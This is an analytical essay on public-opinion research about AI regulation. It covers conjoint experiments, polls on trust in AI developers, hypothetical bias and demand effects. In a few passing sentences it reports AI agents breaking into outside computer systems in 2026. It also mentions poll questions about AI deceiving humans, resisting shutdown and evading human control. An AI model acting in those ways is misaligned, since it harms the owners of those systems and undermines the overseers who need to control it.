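An earlier experiment used more concrete trade-offs. Ehret (2022), in *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*, reports a 2019 conjoint experiment in which 932 people in Germany, the United Kingdom, India, Chile and China each saw five pairs of algorithms and had to pick one from each pair to prohibit.

Two of the seven features were economic: how likely the algorithm was to put the respondent and people like them out of work, and whether it would create new jobs. Four were ethical, which the paper calls "normative": whether the algorithm collected personal data with or without consent, whether it was easy or impossible to understand, whether it discriminated, and whether it made choices between people and things. The seventh was where the algorithm would operate, such as in factories or the justice system.

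The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that respondents would ban an algorithm.

| Feature | Germany | UK | Chile | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of unemployment | +15 | +11 | +11 | +7 | +7 (somewhat high risk) |
| New jobs | −13 | −14 | −9 | −13 | −7* |
| Data collection without consent | +22 | +14 | no clear effect | +9* | +8 |
| Discrimination | +17 | +10 | +9 | +4* | +2* |

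*Not statistically significant at the 5% level.

German, British and Chilean respondents also objected more than Chinese and Indian respondents to algorithms that are hard to understand. Where the algorithm operated and whether it made choices between people and things had little detectable effect.

Surprisingly, new jobs roughly cancelled the risk of unemployment in every country, even though the risk fell on the respondent and the jobs would go to society in general. A selfish respondent should have cared much more about the risk. But the experiment presented both as facts. Outside it, a worker would probably find a warning of unemployment easier to believe than a promise of new jobs.

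Ehret argues that ethical problems vastly outweigh economic benefits, and supports this by combining the features into whole algorithms. One collects data without consent, discriminates, chooses between people and money, and is impossible for anyone to understand. Even when that algorithm created jobs and carried little risk of unemployment, people in no country were clearly less willing than average to ban it, and Germans were more willing. Germans were less willing than average to ban an algorithm with good ethical features, even when it threatened jobs and created none. People in the other four countries were about as willing as average to ban it.

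That comparison sets four ethical features against two economic ones, which favours ethics. A rougher but more even test adds up the effects in the table for two of each. In Germany, data collection without consent and discrimination total 39 points, compared with 28 for moving from new jobs and no risk to no new jobs and a high risk. In the United Kingdom the totals are almost equal, at 24 and 25. The economic total is larger in China (20 to 13), India (14 to 10) and Chile (20 to about 9). So the conclusion that ethics outweighs jobs seems right for Germany, but elsewhere it depends on how many features are counted on each side and how bad the worst version of each feature is.

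The sums are only indicative. The samples averaged fewer than 190 people per country, which is why a 9-point effect in China could fall short of statistical significance. All respondents had volunteered for online panels or paid online work, and the Indian sample was 70% male, with an average age of about 28. Ehret expected respondents in richer countries to give more weight to ethics relative to jobs and calls the results somewhat supportive, but five unrepresentative samples can't settle whether they do.

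However, they fit the later experiment well. Germany and the United Kingdom had the strongest ethical objections in 2019 and the strongest preference for safety in 2025, while India and China had some of the weakest objections and preferences. The two studies used different panels, features and questions, so quirks of either study probably don't explain the pattern. It could still reflect traits that online respondents in a country share, such as youth or enthusiasm for technology.

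### Jobs, profits and strict rules

A larger survey on jobs and workplace AI, reported by Social Europe in September 2026, covered 24,493 people in eleven advanced economies: the United States, South Korea, the United Kingdom and eight other European countries. A majority in every country wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI. Support ranged from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom.

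The survey also asked how strictly governments should regulate AI that displaces workers in three scenarios. Demand for strict regulation was highest when the job losses brought firms no extra profit, lower when they raised profits, and lowest when AI created new jobs as well as destroying old ones. This matches the offsetting effect of new jobs in Ehret's experiment.

People were somewhat more tolerant of job losses that raised company profits than of job losses that benefited nobody. If resentment of corporations were driving their answers, the losses that enriched firms should have provoked the strongest demand for rules. People may have expected some of the profits to reach workers or the state, or thought that job losses are worse when they serve no purpose.

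This part of the survey is weaker evidence of cause and effect than a conjoint experiment. The article says respondents answered under three scenarios but doesn't mention random assignment. If everyone answered all three, they could see what was changing, and some would have adjusted their answers because the new scenario seemed to call for it. The article gives two different dates for the fieldwork, spring 2024 and 2024 to 2025. It reports the size of the shifts only in general terms, except that new jobs brought the predicted level of regulation below "moderate" for every ideological group but the left.

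Ideology predicted how strictly people wanted to regulate better than any other personal characteristic did. But Lundgren and Tallberg found that it hardly affected support for AI regulation or preferences about its purpose. Differences in the survey questions probably explain the contradiction. Left and right have long disagreed about whether workers or shareholders should gain from automation, so people can answer that question based on their existing politics. The choice between safety and innovation doesn't yet divide the parties as clearly.

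Telling people about job losses may have less effect when they don't have to compare options. In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, a 2025 experiment, the treatment groups read news about technology's impact on employment, in some cases on their own type of job. On average, they became only modestly more favourable to regulation than a placebo group, although people who knew more about technology responded strongly to the news about AI. In a conjoint table, unemployment has its own row and respondents must decide immediately, whereas readers of a news story have to work out what it has to do with regulation. The conjoint effects may therefore overstate how much ordinary news about jobs would change minds.

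### Rules and uses, but not projects

None of these experiments had respondents read about a company building a frontier model and say whether it should continue. No published conjoint or vignette experiment appears to have measured how support for such a project changes with who develops the model, whether outsiders test or audit it, or what protects people from it.

The studies closest to this question each leave out something important. Lundgren and Tallberg varied who writes the rules, not who builds the system. Their safety proposals stated the aim of strengthening people's safety but not the means, so respondents may have had in mind outside testing, an audit, a legal limit on training, or no specific measure.

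Ehret's consent feature is closer to a human-safety safeguard, because it protects people from a specific harm and respondents weighed it against jobs. Its absence made Germans 22 points more likely to ban an algorithm. But every algorithm in the experiment had a stated data policy, so the 22-point difference could reflect alarm at an algorithm that takes data without consent, reassurance from one that asks first, or both. In the 2024 vignette, the comparison with the control arm suggested that most of the effect was alarm. Nobody knows whether the same would be true of safeguards that protect people.

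## Does support for a project with safeguards show trust in its developer?

Someone who thinks AI companies routinely lie about safety could still have given the project in the 2024 vignette the highest score, because the description included welfare safeguards and the respondent had no reason to question whether the company really had them. A very trusting person could also have opposed the project because they disliked the idea of software that feels pain.

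Respondents never had to rely on the developer's word, so their support for the project shows what they want from it rather than trust in the developer. The vignette named no company, so opinions of Meta or Google had little effect on their answers. It also described each respondent as a well-informed employee, who can judge a safety claim far better than someone reading a press release.

The vignette's best evidence of trust comes from the control arm, which did not mention safeguards. On average, US adults in that arm answered as if they were 78% sure that the company had them. But people might assume that an imagined employer has safeguards without assuming the same of OpenAI, and other explanations also fit the average responses.

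### When the safeguards are only a claim

The vignette results give a rough idea of how much support could depend on whether people believe a claim about safeguards. US adults averaged +0.25 with safeguards and −0.70 without. Suppose again that people who are unsure give a mixture of the two answers, and that *b* is the probability they assign to the safeguards being real:

$$\text{support} = 0.25\,b - 0.70\,(1 - b)$$

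Suppose also that half of all companies have safeguards and announce them, and that a fraction *f* of the other half make the same announcement falsely. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an announcement is true is

$$b = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5f} = \frac{1}{1 + f}$$

| Companies without safeguards that claim to have them (invented) | Probability that a claim is true | Predicted support |
|---|---|---|
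| None | 100% | +0.25 |
| 10% | 91% | +0.16 |
| 50% | 67% | −0.07 |
| All | 50% | −0.23 |

If every company without safeguards would lie about them, people learn nothing from the announcement, and support is almost half a point lower than when they know that the safeguards exist. A respondent's trust in developers is roughly their guess at *f*. The 2024 experiment can't be used to estimate that guess, because its respondents didn't have to make one.

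The mixture may also overestimate support for companies, because people who suspect a company of lying about its safeguards might rate it lower for the lie as well as for the lack of safeguards.

### An experiment on belief

To measure trust, researchers could keep the safeguards the same and vary who vouches for them. In three arms, the company, an independent auditor, or a government agency would say that the safeguards are in place. Two more arms would copy the 2024 experiment, one stating the safeguards as fact and the other omitting them. Everyone who read about safeguards would say how likely they think it is that the company has them, and whether they support or oppose the project.

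The experiment needs to ask about both support and likelihood. If an auditor's report wins more support than the company's own statement, people may believe the auditor more, or they may just like a project that lets auditors in. A higher likelihood rating would suggest that they believe the auditor more. A cleaner version would have an auditor inspect the company in all three arms and change only who announces the result.

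Asking whether a claim is true may make respondents doubt it, so half of them should answer the question about support first. Respondents should also read about the company as outsiders, perhaps in a news story. Human-safety safeguards would make a better first test than welfare safeguards, because an auditor can check whether a company tests its model for help with building weapons, but there is no agreed test for whether software is in pain.

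Such a survey would have to be fairly large. If people thought that half of the companies without safeguards would lie about having them, but that only 10% of those companies could get a false report past an auditor, the gap in support would be 0.23 points, according to the table. Detecting that gap with 80% power would take about 480 people per arm. The three arms with different sources would need about 1,440 people in total, nearly twice the number of US adults who answered the 2024 question.

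### Do people trust AI companies?

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of US adults published on 30 September, asked directly about trust in the leaders of AI companies. It found that 3% had a lot of trust in them, 21% had some, 29% had "not so much" and 45% had none at all.

The question was about leaders, which may have made the answers more negative. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) reports a survey of 1,566 registered voters in May 2026. Voters viewed Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft positively by an average of 20 points, but they viewed the executives of all eight companies in the survey negatively.

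The same voters viewed Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and X/xAI negatively, by 20 to 42 points, so a question about "AI companies" may get different answers depending on which ones come to mind. When asked which of the eight they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59% chose none of them or were unsure. Google came first with 10%. (Veleonis is a consultancy that advises leaders on public opinion, so a finding that AI companies have neglected public opinion is good for its business.)

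People also mean different things by trust. In an earlier Quinnipiac phone poll of 1,397 adults in March 2026, only 5% thought that organisations representing their interests were driving the development of AI, and 47% said that this was not the case, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. But a company that serves its shareholders instead can still tell the truth about its safeguards.

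A question in Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) comes closer to measuring belief. In June, the polling company asked 1,690 US adults whom they trusted more to determine whether a model was safe. Of these, 30% chose the US government, 14% chose the AI company Anthropic, and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Since the question only compares the two, some of those who picked the government may not have believed either. The 56% also suggest a limit of the experiment on belief, since a vignette would get answers from many people who wouldn't have followed the story in real life.

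Verasight also asked about the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry. Of the respondents, 43% thought the proposals were designed mainly to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were designed mainly to protect the public, 15% saw both motives equally, and a third did not know. People who think a company's proposals are mainly self-serving would probably discount its announcements about safeguards too.

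### Who should set the standards, and who should check them?

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of adults supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. That wording, taken from the press release, is better than most because it includes a drawback. However, it doesn't specify how much development would slow or who the standards should be independent of. Respondents could have pictured standards set by a government agency, a professional body or a group of scientists.

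Two other polls offer more detail, but they come from organisations that campaign on AI policy. The AI Policy Institute describes its polling as independent, but its executive director says in *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, a press release on an earlier poll, that voters want safety and security, "not an industry-led approach". The other, the Future of Life Institute, published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on certain AI research.

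*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) surveyed 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June, using opt-in online panels. The margin of error was 4.2 points. Several questions asked voters to choose between two approaches.

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-led or company-led safety standards | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| Required or voluntary government review before release | 65% | 22% | 14% |
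| Mandatory guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory guardrails or a temporary ban on more powerful systems | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful systems or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |

The full wording, in AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), makes some of these results less clear-cut. Under company-led standards, companies would both write the standards and judge whether they were meeting them. Neither of the two options fit a voter who was happy for companies to write the rules but wanted someone else to check compliance.

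In the institute's question, 72% of the voters who made a choice preferred government-led standards. The US results of the seven-country conjoint experiment on AI regulation imply that only about 52% would choose a proposal in which government writes the rules over one in which firms do. That experiment varied who would write the rules but not who would do the checking, so the gap may arise because people mind companies writing rules much less than companies checking their own work. The comparison can't settle this, because the conjoint experiment also gave respondents other features to think about, and the introduction to the institute's question mentioned risks to the public and national security.

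The institute says that most of its policy questions paired each option with its strongest objection, but the question about guardrails versus no regulation did not. The guardrails option included preventing bioweapons and stopping AI from evading human control. Under the no-regulation option, users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity, and the wording included no argument for it, such as faster progress or competition with China. Given that wording, it is not surprising that guardrails won by 78% to 8%.

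Support was usually lower in questions that included objections. When a question included critics' warnings about government influence and slower development, 59% supported government safety testing and 23% opposed it. A bill requiring companies to test their most powerful systems before release had 71% support, even though the question included similar objections.

Universities have found comparable majorities for oversight. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 59% of Americans wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, while 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. The University of Maryland found that 78% favoured letting the government audit AI programs already in use and require companies to fix any problems. The AI Policy Institute's wording therefore didn't create the majority for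 oversight, though it may have inflated some of the institute's margins.

Support for a ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative changed from no regulation to guardrails. Most voters would apparently let companies keep building more powerful systems under mandatory rules. People who thought developers would evade any rule would have good reason to prefer the ban, so voters seem to distrust unsupervised companies but have some confidence that oversight would work.

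### What safeguards do people expect?

The Future of Life Institute's poll includes a forecast directly relevant to the vignette's control arm. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October. Respondents read that expert-level AI would perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks and pursue complex goals independently. The description named Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the companies working on it, and mentioned benefits and risks.

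Half of the respondents expected someone to develop expert-level AI with minimal safeguards. They made up about two-thirds of the 75% who expected anyone to develop it.

The forecast is hard to reconcile with the idea that US adults in the control arm were 78% sure of safeguards. It was about an industry, while the vignette was about one imaginary company. But "safeguards" in the forecast presumably meant protection for people, and it would be strange to expect companies to neglect that while looking after their software's welfare. The forecast is therefore a reason to doubt that trust alone kept support up in the control arm, and it makes the other explanations, such as bad news weighing more than good news, somewhat more plausible.

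The forecast doesn't measure trust in companies directly either. People may expect minimal safeguards because they think that governments won't require stronger ones, or that competition will force even well-meaning companies to skimp on safety.

When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, technology companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. One in five adults said they trusted no one for guidance on AI safety.

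Adults who scored low on a quiz about what AI can do ranked technology companies first as decision-makers, and trusted AI company executives and engineers as much as university researchers. The consultancy concludes that people who know more about AI's capabilities are more sceptical and want stronger regulation. But respondents scored points for saying that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown. People who find AI frightening would tend to give those answers however much they knew about it, so some of the link between knowledge and caution comes from how the quiz was scored.

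### Companies, armies and the United Nations

Before chatbots became popular, Americans rated technology companies fairly well compared with other institutions. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) report a June 2018 survey of 2,000 US adults. Half had a fair amount or a great deal of confidence in university researchers to develop AI in the best interests of the public, 49% in the US military and 44% in technology companies. For managing the development and use of AI, 41% had that much confidence in technology companies and only 26% in the federal government.

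The 44% is not comparable with the 24% in Quinnipiac's September poll, so the difference between them does not show that trust has collapsed. One question was about technology companies and the other about the leaders of AI companies, and "a fair amount of confidence" is not the same as "some trust".

Americans in 2018 also had less confidence in individual technology companies than in technology companies in general. More than four in ten had no confidence in Facebook to develop AI. If the same pattern holds in vignettes, respondents will judge an unnamed company more favorably than a named one.

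Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, put a similar question to machine-learning researchers in September and October 2019. They invited 3,030 people with papers at two leading conferences, and 524 completed at least part of the survey. They asked respondents to suppose that an organisation could strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI, and to rate how much they trusted it to do so in the public's best interests, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal).

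Trust in the US military averaged 0.73 among researchers working in the United States and 1.56 among the US public surveyed in 2018. Researchers trusted the United Nations more than the public did, with averages of 1.74 and 1.06. Researchers gave their highest scores, above 2, to non-governmental scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations. Both groups trusted Facebook less than any other American technology company.

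The public was asked about its confidence in an organisation to develop or manage AI, so the averages are only roughly comparable. But the averages for the military differ by 0.83 points on a scale from 0 to 3, and slightly different wording is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Much of the trust or distrust people report in AI developers probably has little to do with AI. Zhang and Dafoe note that their results resemble Americans' general attitudes to public institutions, with high confidence in the military and low confidence in elected officials. Few respondents are likely to have known how good the military was at machine learning. A poll about trust in AI developers may also pick up opinions about billionaires or social media that people formed long before they had heard of frontier models.

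Of the companies listed, researchers had relatively high trust in OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft. The 2018 survey of the public used OpenAI as an example of a non-profit organisation. It announced its change to a "capped-profit" company in March 2019, between the two surveys.

### Distrust of developers, or caution about powerful technology?

People may want outside checks because they distrust the companies building AI, or because they think any powerful technology needs checks, whoever builds it. Either reason would lead large majorities to support independent standards, but if the reason is distrust, people who trust developers should be much less interested in those standards.

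Quinnipiac's September totals allow a partial test. In that poll, 24% of adults had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 14% did not support independent standards. Even if everyone in that 14% trusted the leaders, 10 of the 24 points would remain, so at least two-fifths of the people who trusted the leaders supported independent standards. The true share is probably a good deal higher, because some of the people who didn't support standards must have distrusted the leaders.

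The seven-country study found no link between trust in technology firms and demand for regulation after controlling for how risky people thought AI was. That control weakens the evidence against distrust as the cause. If distrust makes AI seem riskier, and the perceived risk makes people want regulation, controlling for risk would hide part of the effect of distrust.

People who trust developers can still have good reason to want them checked. Most people think their neighbours are competent drivers and still want driving tests. Suppose someone is 95% confident that each of ten developers is careful, and the developers' failings are independent. The chance that all ten are careful is then 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. If one careless developer could do great harm, even this trusting person would have good reason to want every developer tested.

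Several results suggest that people favor checks on AI in general. In 2018, 82% of Americans agreed with a statement that AI, robots or both require careful management. Zhang and Dafoe randomly varied which of these the statement mentioned and found no detectable difference in agreement. No version specified who would build the technology. In a 2019 survey, 59% of machine-learning researchers supported prepublication review of work with some chance of adverse impact, which would be a check on their own profession. In March 2026, 81% of Americans wanted a human as well as AI to read medical scans, even if AI had proved more accurate, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

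People don't seem to need much confidence in the regulator either. In Veleonis's survey, 58% of voters favoured more federal regulation and 83% distrusted Congress to regulate AI responsibly, so at least 41% held both views. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters wanted a careful approach to AI, but there was little agreement on who should regulate it.

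People who expect AI to do harm are also more likely to want more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 US adults in February and March. Among people who expected AI to have a very negative impact on the country, 83% said the government had done too little to regulate it. Even among those who expected a very positive impact, 43% said so, though that group probably had fewer than 100 people. When the center repeated the question in June and July for *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 63% of heavy AI users and 71% of non-users said the government had done too little.

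Distrust of developers explains more of the results when polls ask who should check the models. Voters surveyed by the AI Policy Institute preferred required review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. The government would test the models under either system, but companies could refuse under the voluntary one. Voters who trusted every developer to volunteer would have had little reason to insist on a requirement. The preference for government-led standards over company-led ones, under which companies would have judged themselves, also suggests distrust, as does respondents' suspicion of the industry's own proposals in Verasight's poll.

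The most likely interpretation is that most of the demand for checks comes from general caution, and that distrust makes people unwilling to leave the checking to companies. The evidence for the role of distrust is weaker, because none of these polls varied the developer while keeping the system the same.

An experiment could test whether caution or distrust is the main cause by describing one AI system, randomly naming a technology company, a university or the military as its builder, and asking how much outside review it should face. The answers should hardly depend on the builder if the main cause is caution, but should vary with each group's trust in the builder if it is distrust. If trust still follows the pattern in the 2018 and 2019 surveys, machine-learning researchers would want much stricter review when the military was the builder, while the public would want about the same review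 for the military as for a university.

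## Would the answers hold outside the survey, and do they still hold?

People's answers to the 2024 vignette may not match what they would do, because they could strongly oppose the project without quitting a job, giving up a chatbot or writing to a politician.

### When answering costs nothing

Economists have mostly studied this problem with money. They compare what people say they would pay for something with what people actually pay, and call the gap hypothetical bias. Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, drew 83 comparisons from 28 studies that used the same method to obtain both figures. In the median comparison, the stated amount was 1.35 times the real one. The mean ratio was 2.60, but it fell to 1.54 without ten extreme cases, which averaged 10.3. A later analysis of 87 studies, *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical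 Bias*, found that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of two.

People described small payments fairly accurately and exaggerated large ones. In Murphy and colleagues' simplest model, someone who says $10 will pay about $10, while someone who says $32.50 will pay about half that. The bias was also smaller when people chose between options, as they do in a conjoint experiment, than when they named a price. Some studies tried to correct the bias, for instance by reminding people of their budgets or warning them about exaggeration. In the nine studies that reported results both with and without a correction, the correction reduced the mean ratio of stated to actual payments from 5.42 to 1.59.

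A support scale has no such ratio, because there is no payment to compare the answers with. If everyone overstates their support by the same amount, the differences between the arms stay the same, but if people exaggerate in proportion to their true feelings, the differences are exaggerated too. Halving every answer would reduce the gap between safeguards and no safeguards among US adults from 0.95 to about 0.48, still a substantial effect.

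### A test against real votes

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities used referendums to decide which immigrants could become citizens. Voters received a leaflet with a short description of each applicant, including age, education, country of origin and language skills, and then accepted or rejected each one by secret ballot. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) recreated these decisions in a survey more than ten years later. They recruited 1,979 citizens at random from the same municipalities and analysed the answers of those who said they had voted in such referendums.

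Each respondent completed ten tasks in one of five formats. Some read about one applicant at a time and others about two, either in a paragraph (a vignette) or in a table (a conjoint). Most accepted or rejected each applicant separately, but one group had to choose between the two. The table compares 21 effects of applicants' characteristics in the survey with the same effects in the real votes. The last row comes from a separate survey of students and staff at a university in Zurich.

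| Format | Average error | Largest error | Effects significantly different from the real votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants, table | 2 points | 9 points | 4 of 21 |
| Two applicants, paragraphs | 3 points | 15 points | 4 of 21 |
| Two applicants, table, forced choice | 4 points | 21 points | 6 of 21 |
| One applicant, table | 5 points | 19 points | 7 of 21 |
| One applicant, paragraph | 4 points | 17 points | 9 of 21 |
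| Forced choice, university sample | 7 points | 28 points | 14 of 21 |

In the real votes, being from Turkey or the former Yugoslavia rather than the Netherlands raised an applicant's chance of rejection by 15 to 19 percentage points. The penalty was almost exactly the same when survey respondents saw two applicants in a table. When they read a paragraph about one applicant, none of the effects of origin was statistically distinguishable from zero, even though this format looked most like the leaflets.

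The most likely explanation is that people put less effort into judging one applicant at a time. In the single-paragraph format, 72% of respondents accepted every applicant they saw, compared with 56% of those who saw two applicants in a table. If 72% accept everyone, the penalty among the other 28% would have to be 61 points to produce an overall penalty of 17 points.

The 2024 experiment also used a single vignette, a format with a poor record. If its respondents tended to give the same answer whatever they read, as in the Swiss study, that would make effects look smaller, so the true effect of safeguards could be larger still than the large one measured. The problem may not carry over fully, because the 2024 respondents judged one project rather than ten applicants and had less opportunity to get bored. Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint study of AI regulation used forced choices between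 pairs, the format that was off by 4 points on average in Switzerland. An error of that size would still leave most of the 12.5-point effect they found for safety.

The survey was much worse at predicting how many applicants voters would reject. The best format implied a rejection rate of 21%, while the real rate was 37%. People were evidently more generous in the survey than when they voted, although their reasons for preferring one applicant to another were similar. By analogy, the 48% support among US adults for the AI project with safeguards is less reliable than the gap in support between that version and the others.

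The poor results at the university suggest that a survey's accuracy can depend on who takes it. Students and staff there answered questions in the same forced-choice format as the main survey, but they did not penalize Turkish or Yugoslav applicants. That is also a reason for caution about the 2024 experiment, because its US adults had volunteered for an online panel.

### Why an AI project is a harder case

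The Swiss respondents had made this kind of decision before, and the researchers could copy the information that voters had received. The 2024 vignette asked people to imagine being an employee in 2034 and judge a model that doesn't exist. No one has ever voted on such a project, so there are no results to compare the answers with.

Most people don't expect to have a say in what AI companies build, either. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who worries about losing his job to AI, says, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

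The real decisions closest to the survey question are an engineer's choice of employer, a customer's choice of chatbot and a voter's choice of candidate. Each depends on much more than support for one project. An engineer who opposes the project may stay for the salary, and a voter may care more about taxes. Even a sincere answer to the vignette would therefore predict behavior poorly.

Whether respondents would act on their views matters less to anyone who only wants to know their attitudes. A government deciding whether to permit a project may want to know whether the public approves, even if nobody would protest. But a real project would attract campaigns for and against it, and respondents in May 2024 answered without hearing either side.

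### Do people say what researchers want to hear?

Respondents may guess what a survey is testing and answer in ways that support the researchers' hypothesis, which psychologists call an experimenter demand effect. This is an obvious concern with the 2024 vignette, because a sentence saying that a company has no safeguards against its model's pain makes it easy to guess what the researchers are interested in.

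Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested whether respondents give the answers they think researchers want by telling people the hypothesis. They repeated five well-known experiments in surveys of more than 12,000 people. One was the scenario about attacking a country that is developing nuclear weapons, in which some respondents read that the country is a democracy. Another had people choose among news stories from outlets such as Fox News and MSNBC, to see whether they preferred the outlet friendly to their own party.

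Mummolo and Peterson randomly chose who would learn the purpose of each experiment. If people try to help, the experiment's effect should be larger among those who know the hypothesis, so the demand effect is a difference between two differences:

$$\text{demand effect} = (\bar{Y}_{\text{treatment}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}})_{\text{told}} - (\bar{Y}_{\text{treatment}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}})_{\text{not told}}$$

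In one version of the news experiment, some people read that the researchers expected them to prefer friendly outlets, and others read that the researchers expected the opposite. Neither group changed its answers to match. Across the experiments, telling participants the hypothesis did not make the results more favourable to it.

Some respondents were also offered 25 cents if their answers supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, the offer increased the effect of describing the country as a democracy by 14 percentage points. In the samples from Qualtrics, a survey company, it had no detectable effect. So some people can produce the expected result when paid, but they don't seem to do so for free. Many others don't notice what the researchers expect. A large share couldn't pick the hypothesis from a list even a few minutes after reading it.

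People who worked out the purpose without help might still have influenced the ordinary results. To check, Mummolo and Peterson measured the effect in a second experiment among people who had correctly guessed the purpose of the first. It was 6 points larger for them than for everyone else, with a standard error of 4. Even if that difference is real and due entirely to demand, it would inflate an average effect by only 2 to 3 points, because most people didn't guess correctly.

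The five-point support scale spans four points, so 3% of it is 0.12 points. Subtracting that from the gap between safeguards and no safeguards would leave 0.83 points among US adults and 1.02 among AI researchers. Support among US adults was also 0.21 points higher with safeguards than when the text didn't mention them, a difference already too small to distinguish from noise. Subtracting 0.12 points would remove more than half of it.

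Other evidence is less uniform. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 52 studies and found that explicit cues about what the researchers expected moved responses in that direction by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Among the US adults in the 2024 experiment, that would be about a quarter of a point. The predicted range for effects in new studies is −0.46 to 0.89 standard deviations, and an effect at the top of that range would exceed the whole gap of 0.95 points. However, respondents to the AI vignette had to guess what the researchers expected.

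Tests closer to the vignette are more reassuring. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports three experiments with 2,254 people on Prolific, the platform that supplied the US adults in the 2024 survey. One used a vignette about a moral dilemma. Learning the hypothesis changed what people thought the study was about but had no detectable effect on their answers. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the evidence in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and also conclude that the potential impact is limited. AI researchers could be different, since many of them design experiments and may be quicker to spot a study's purpose.

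Mummolo and Peterson distinguish demand effects from social desirability bias, the tendency to give the answer that sounds respectable, whatever the researcher hopes to find. Telling respondents the hypothesis doesn't test for this bias. A respondent might not care whether software suffers but still object in a survey because they feel a decent person would.

For welfare safeguards this pressure is probably weak, because people don't agree on what a decent person should think. Fewer than half of each group wanted society to protect the welfare of AI systems for the systems' own sake. Dreksler and colleagues found much less support for protecting such systems than for protecting animals or the environment. The level was closer to support for protecting businesses. About a fifth of each group was willing to support the project without safeguards. The pressure would be stronger in an experiment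 on human-safety safeguards, since hardly anyone wants to appear indifferent to people getting hurt.

### What has changed since May 2024

In 2026, AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into outside computer systems while their own developers were running them, and pauses in training followed. By October, according to the Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, even leaders of companies building frontier models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. President Trump resisted a slowdown, citing competition with China.

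The article reports a poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC), in which 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. The center's summary, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), adds that eight in ten thought the government should prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

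People who think AI is moving too fast don't necessarily want it to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a survey of 2,051 US adults from 16 to 18 September. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but very few wanted to halt AI completely. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, which is hard to combine with slowing down.

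To find out whether the incidents changed opinion, we would need answers to an identically worded question from before and after July 2026. The closest earlier result to AP-NORC's is from January, when Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reported that 60% of registered voters said the use of AI was moving too quickly, 30% said the pace was right and 6% said it was too slow. But Fox asked about the use of AI and AP-NORC about its development, and AP-NORC's sample included adults who aren't registered to vote. The Fox poll alone had a margin of error of 3 points, so a 4-point difference could easily be chance.

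Concern was also rising before the incidents. Balara reports that 63% of voters in a December 2025 Fox News poll were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points from two years earlier. If the share of people who think AI is moving too fast had been growing at the same rate, it would have risen by 2 or 3 points between January and the autumn even without the incidents.

The polls' results also differ by age. In January, voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to say that AI use was moving too quickly, but in the AP-NORC poll younger people were more concerned. The wording of the questions may explain the reversal. It is less likely that the incidents frightened younger people, because Fox had already found the previous December that younger voters favored a slower pace of development more than older voters did.

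### More worry need not mean a different effect

Even a clear rise in concern wouldn't show that safeguards now have a different effect on support. The table starts with the 2024 averages for US adults and adds three invented changes, all of which lower average support across the arms.

| US adults | No safeguards | Nothing said | Safeguards | Safeguards minus nothing said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
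| 2024 result | −0.70 | +0.04 | +0.25 | 0.21 |
| Everyone is 0.3 points less favourable | −1.00 | −0.26 | −0.05 | 0.21 |
| People are only 50% sure of unmentioned safeguards | −0.70 | −0.23 | +0.25 | 0.48 |
| Safeguards matter half as much | −0.70 | −0.33 | −0.23 | 0.10 |

In the first hypothetical case, people dislike all the projects more, but safeguards make the same difference as before. In the second, news about developers has made people less willing to assume that a company takes precautions it hasn't mentioned. Under the earlier model, in which US adults in the control arm answered as if they were 78% sure of safeguards, announcing safeguards would then raise support by more than twice as much as in 2024.

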